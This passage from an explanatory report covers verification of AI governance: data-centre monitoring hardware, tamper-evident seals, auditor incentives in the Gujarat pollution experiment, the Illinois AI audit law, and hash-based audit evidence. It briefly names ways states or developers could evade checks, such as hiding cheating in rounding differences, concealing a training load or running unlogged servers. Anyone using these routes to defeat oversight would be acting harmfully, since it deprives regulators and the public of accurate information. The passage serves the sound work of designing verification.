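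Taps are much simpler than AI chips, and each side could build its own and compare the recordings, so the second approach is more plausible between rivals. Nobody has tested it at the scale of a modern data centre, though. AI chips also do not always round numbers the same way, so inspectors would have to accept small differences between the original computation and the repeat, and a cheater might hide something in those differences.

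A larger weakness of both approaches is that they cover only the data centres and chips the inspectors know about. Power use can reveal others, but training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours per day, according to Ansari. An ordinary office or factory could hide that average load of 150 kilowatts. The largest training runs now use far more power and are harder to conceal.

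Records from cloud companies can also help. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, when nobody was trying to evade detection. If the software were equally accurate for training runs and other jobs, and 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs, it would flag 95 of them along with 495 other jobs. Inspectors would have to investigate 590 cases, most of them false alarms.

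In a 2025 study, Mauricio Baker and colleagues therefore recommended combining several independent methods, including chip features, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all the technical checks and also keep its own engineers from reporting it.

### Why some researchers aim for tamper-evident devices

Ansari argues that treaty hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that nobody can open it without leaving traces, rather than tamper-proof. This is a more modest goal, since a device that no state could ever break into is probably impossible to build, and nobody could show that it was unbreakable. A tamper-evident device might have a casing with a random pattern that nobody can copy, or sensors that erase its secret key if anyone drills into it.

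The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works this way. Its inspectors put numbered seals on containers of nuclear material and leave cameras running between visits. A government could cut a seal with pliers, but the inspectors would notice. The agency says it aims to detect any diversion of material in good time and to deter others through the risk of early detection. In the incentive condition, a seal adds almost nothing to C but brings p close to 1.

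Sampling makes this practical. If a state had altered 2,000 of the 100,000 chips at a site, an inspector who examined 150 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one altered chip, provided that the traces were always visible. If an examination found them only half the time, the inspector would need to examine about 300 chips for the same chance.

Tamper evidence helps less against smuggling, because no inspector will ever see a chip in a secret warehouse. The exception is a chip that erases its key when someone opens it. It could no longer respond to a timing check, and the missing response could be detected remotely. But a broken or stored chip would also fail to respond, so somebody would still have to visit the last known owner.

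Seals also cannot reveal nuclear work that a country hides from inspectors. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared but did not detect its weapons programme. Governments responded in 1997 with an agreement that lets inspectors request access to more places, but only in countries that accept it.

In December 2002 North Korea broke the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals at its Yongbyon reactor site, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The equipment worked as intended, and other governments knew within days. They negotiated and imposed penalties but could not agree on a response that would stop the programme, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. A state that broke the seals on a large AI data centre might need only months to train a forbidden model, so other governments would have to agree in advance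 how to respond.

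## Auditors of AI companies and who pays them

Technical tools have often failed, but so have the auditors they might replace. The inspectors whom North Korea expelled in 2002 worked for an international agency, but most companies choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who reports bad news may therefore lose the client. DigiNotar passed its audits under this arrangement less than a year before an intruder broke in. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen failed to expose the fraud at Enron, an energy company that paid it tens of millions of dollars a year and collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies, but the companies still choose and pay them.

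### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether payment affects auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants that could pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

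In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. The sample was all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit from a private firm. During 2009 and 2010, 233 of them, chosen at random, followed new rules that made four changes, and the other 240 kept the old ones.

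1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the more accurate half of the auditors, and 40,000 or 35,000 to the rest.

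Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5 per cent under the new rules, a rate roughly 80 per cent lower.

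When the researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) For one common measure of water pollution, that is about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and air pollution did not fall measurably. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, since the dirtiest plants could cut their pollution a great deal and still exceed it. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also raised the estimate. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

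An honest report exposed the dirtiest plants to the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or ordered its electricity cut off in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. In the incentive condition, honest auditors raised p, the chance of being caught, but plants changed their behaviour only where L, the loss from being caught, was large.

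The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. If nobody had repeated the readings, a plant could have bribed its assigned auditor. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have brought auditors business.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the new rules did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. Reported pollution also jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the jump. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually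 have started colluding with the auditors.

### Checking records or conduct

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1999) that audits often promise more than they can deliver and can distort the work of the organisations they examine. Gujarat's auditors had something physical to measure, but many audits check an organisation's internal controls instead, because an auditor cannot watch everything it does. The organisation learns to produce the records that auditors want to see, and outsiders treat a clean report as evidence of good conduct. A hospital with perfect hygiene training records might still have dirty wards.

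Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, replied that Power had left out the people who would benefit from audits that worked, such as investors, employees and creditors. She also pointed out that an audit can produce unwelcome results even when the company pays for it. In 1997 the accounting firm Ernst & Young, hired by Nike, reported lethal dangers to workers at a factory in Vietnam that made Nike shoes. But Nike had meant to keep the report private, and the public learned of it only because somebody leaked it.

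In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power discussed several criticisms of his book, including that he had picked cases that already fitted his argument. His description fits the old system in Gujarat well. The regulator there considered the audit reports so unreliable that it barely read them. But the Gujarat experiment supports Maltby, because it shows that better rules can make an audit informative.

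### What state laws require of AI developers

Three American states have passed similar safety laws for the largest AI developers. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. Neither requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

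Illinois was the first state to require AI developers to hire independent auditors. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a certain size must hire one every year. The law passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work.

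The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets developers choose and pay their own auditors. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but a developer can still hire a more agreeable auditor the following year, which was the main problem in Gujarat. The auditor must have relevant expertise, but the Act does not set up a body to license auditors or repeat their checks, and its civil penalties apply only to developers.

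The auditor may see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published in redacted form. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits are understandable, but they could make it hard for others to check the auditor's work later.

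The auditor gives its report to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Those officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets or security. The people responsible for imposing a penalty may therefore know less about the findings than the developer does.

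Power's criticism applies to what the auditor checks, which is mainly whether the developer published and followed its own framework. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, but lets the developer set the thresholds. A developer could set them too high, follow its framework and pass the audit. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, and this could expose a framework that nobody takes seriously.

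A developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, the first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A damaging audit report could cost the developer much more in lost business, if the redactions leave enough for customers to understand it.

### Proposals for stronger audits

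*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of whole companies, not just individual models. Auditors would examine confidential records and interview staff to assess how a company trains its models, protects them from theft, uses them internally and makes safety decisions.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper describes this level as the best of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for advanced AI generally. The leading developers should soon reach the second level, at which auditors see more confidential information and take less on trust. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. According to the paper, nobody can yet reach the top two levels.

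Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on payment from the companies they examine. Several co-authors work for organisations that test AI models or sell related services, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits, although some of their recommendations would restrict those organisations.

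| | Gujarat's old rules | Gujarat's experiment | Illinois, from 2028 | Brundage and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer | The developer, under standard terms that prevent shopping |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The developer | Undecided, but the paper wants alternatives to payment by the developer |
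| Who checks the auditor? | The regulator, in theory | Engineers who repeat a fifth of the readings | No special body | A national "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation |
| Who sees the full report? | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The developer | The company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators |

Illinois could make its system more like the experiment's with few changes. The Act already requires large developers to pay a share of the state's cost of administering it. Legislators could have the state collect audit fees the same way and choose the auditors.

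Random assignment every year might work badly, however, because an auditor needs time to learn how a large AI company operates. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer appointments for such cases. There may also be too few qualified auditors, and even auditors who don't depend on their clients' goodwill need enough time and money to do the work. In England, a central body appoints the auditors of nearly all local councils and sets their fees, but auditors finished only about 1 per cent of the 2022–23 audits by the deadline, partly because the firms were short of qualified staff.

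### The accusations against Delve

Software can make audits cheaper, but it can also make unchecked paperwork easier to produce. Delve, an American start-up, automates the preparation of security certificates. Business customers often ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses how the supplier protects data, or for certification under ISO 27001, an international security standard.

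In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused the company Delve of selling fake compliance and of hosting web pages that listed security measures its customers had never put in place. The post, *Delve*, was based partly on leaked reports and named Lovable, which makes an AI coding tool, as one of the customers. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the main claims are that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks.

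Development Corporate, a business website, repeats the claim that 99.8 per cent of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical text, including the same grammatical mistakes. Delve denied that it generated the reports. If that is right, the audit firms that signed them are mainly responsible for their conclusions. The repeated mistakes suggest that nobody read the reports carefully before signing, but identical wording does not prove fraud, because any software that fills in templates will produce it.

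Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve later left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. IANS warns that Delve's customers could face legal consequences if the certificates they relied on are flawed.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that runs its own certification scheme, responded to such controversies by calling for more automation. It wants software to collect and analyse evidence continuously, while people remain accountable for the conclusions. That would help only if the evidence came from the systems themselves, because collecting employees' statements more often does not make false ones true.

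### What an auditor can do with technical evidence

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a safety test on every new version of a model before customers can use it. In an ordinary audit, the developer shows the auditor a folder of test reports. The auditor has to judge whether the folder is complete, and a lenient auditor can easily decide that it is.

Technical evidence leaves less room for that decision. The developer could enter each test in a transparency log before it starts, and protected hardware could sign the result together with the model's hash. The servers that answer customers could attest to the hash of the model they are running. The auditor could then compare the versions that ran with the versions tested. If the servers ran 40 versions and the log shows tests for only 37, the developer has to explain the other three. A second auditor with the same records would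 find the same gap, so the first would risk being caught if they ignored it.

Hashes could also help where a developer forbids copying. An auditor who has to read a document on the developer's premises could keep its hash, which reveals nothing useful about a long document's contents. In a later dispute, a court could use the hash to check whether the developer had produced the same document.

Such records would make repeat checks like those in Gujarat cheaper. If an auditor had wrongly approved five claims, and a second team had a 20 per cent chance of rechecking each claim, independently of the others, the team would have a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, chance of rechecking at least one of the five. Attestations can also show when an audit is out of date. Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change their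 systems constantly. Customers could see from a new hash that the auditor had examined a different version.

The auditor still has to look for what the technical evidence leaves out.

- The developer may run models on servers that do not report to the log. The auditor can compare the log with chip purchases, electricity bills and payments to cloud companies.
- The tests may be too easy. The auditor can write new ones and keep the questions secret until the test starts.
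- Someone may have switched off a protection after the last inspection. The auditor can check working servers on a day the developer does not know in advance.
- Managers may have overruled staff who wanted to delay a release. No attestation records that argument, so the auditor has to read internal messages and talk to the people involved.

Employees will speak openly only if they do not expect to lose their jobs for it. The Illinois Act protects staff responsible for safety who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to an outside auditor, although other laws may protect an employee who talks to one.
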